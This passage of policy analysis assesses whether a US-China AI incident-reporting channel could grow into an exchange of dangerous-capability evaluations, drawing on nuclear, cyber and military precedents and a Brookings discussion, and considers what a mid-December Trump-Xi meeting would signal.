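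Sharing incidents did not lead to sharing tests in any of the precedents. The nuclear convention, the cyber directory and the military lines all concern events that have already happened or are under way, and governments can use them without revealing what their most dangerous technology can do. These cases therefore give no support for expecting the US-China incident channel to grow into an exchange of dangerous-capability evaluations. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, was also cautious at the Brookings discussion. He rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data for it, and thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

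Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Another AI announcement there would fit the pattern of 2026, so it would be weak evidence that the talks now continue without summits. A meeting of their AI officials in a month with no summit would be better evidence, as would a test call on the channel, which the two governments could make before they agree on what an incident is.
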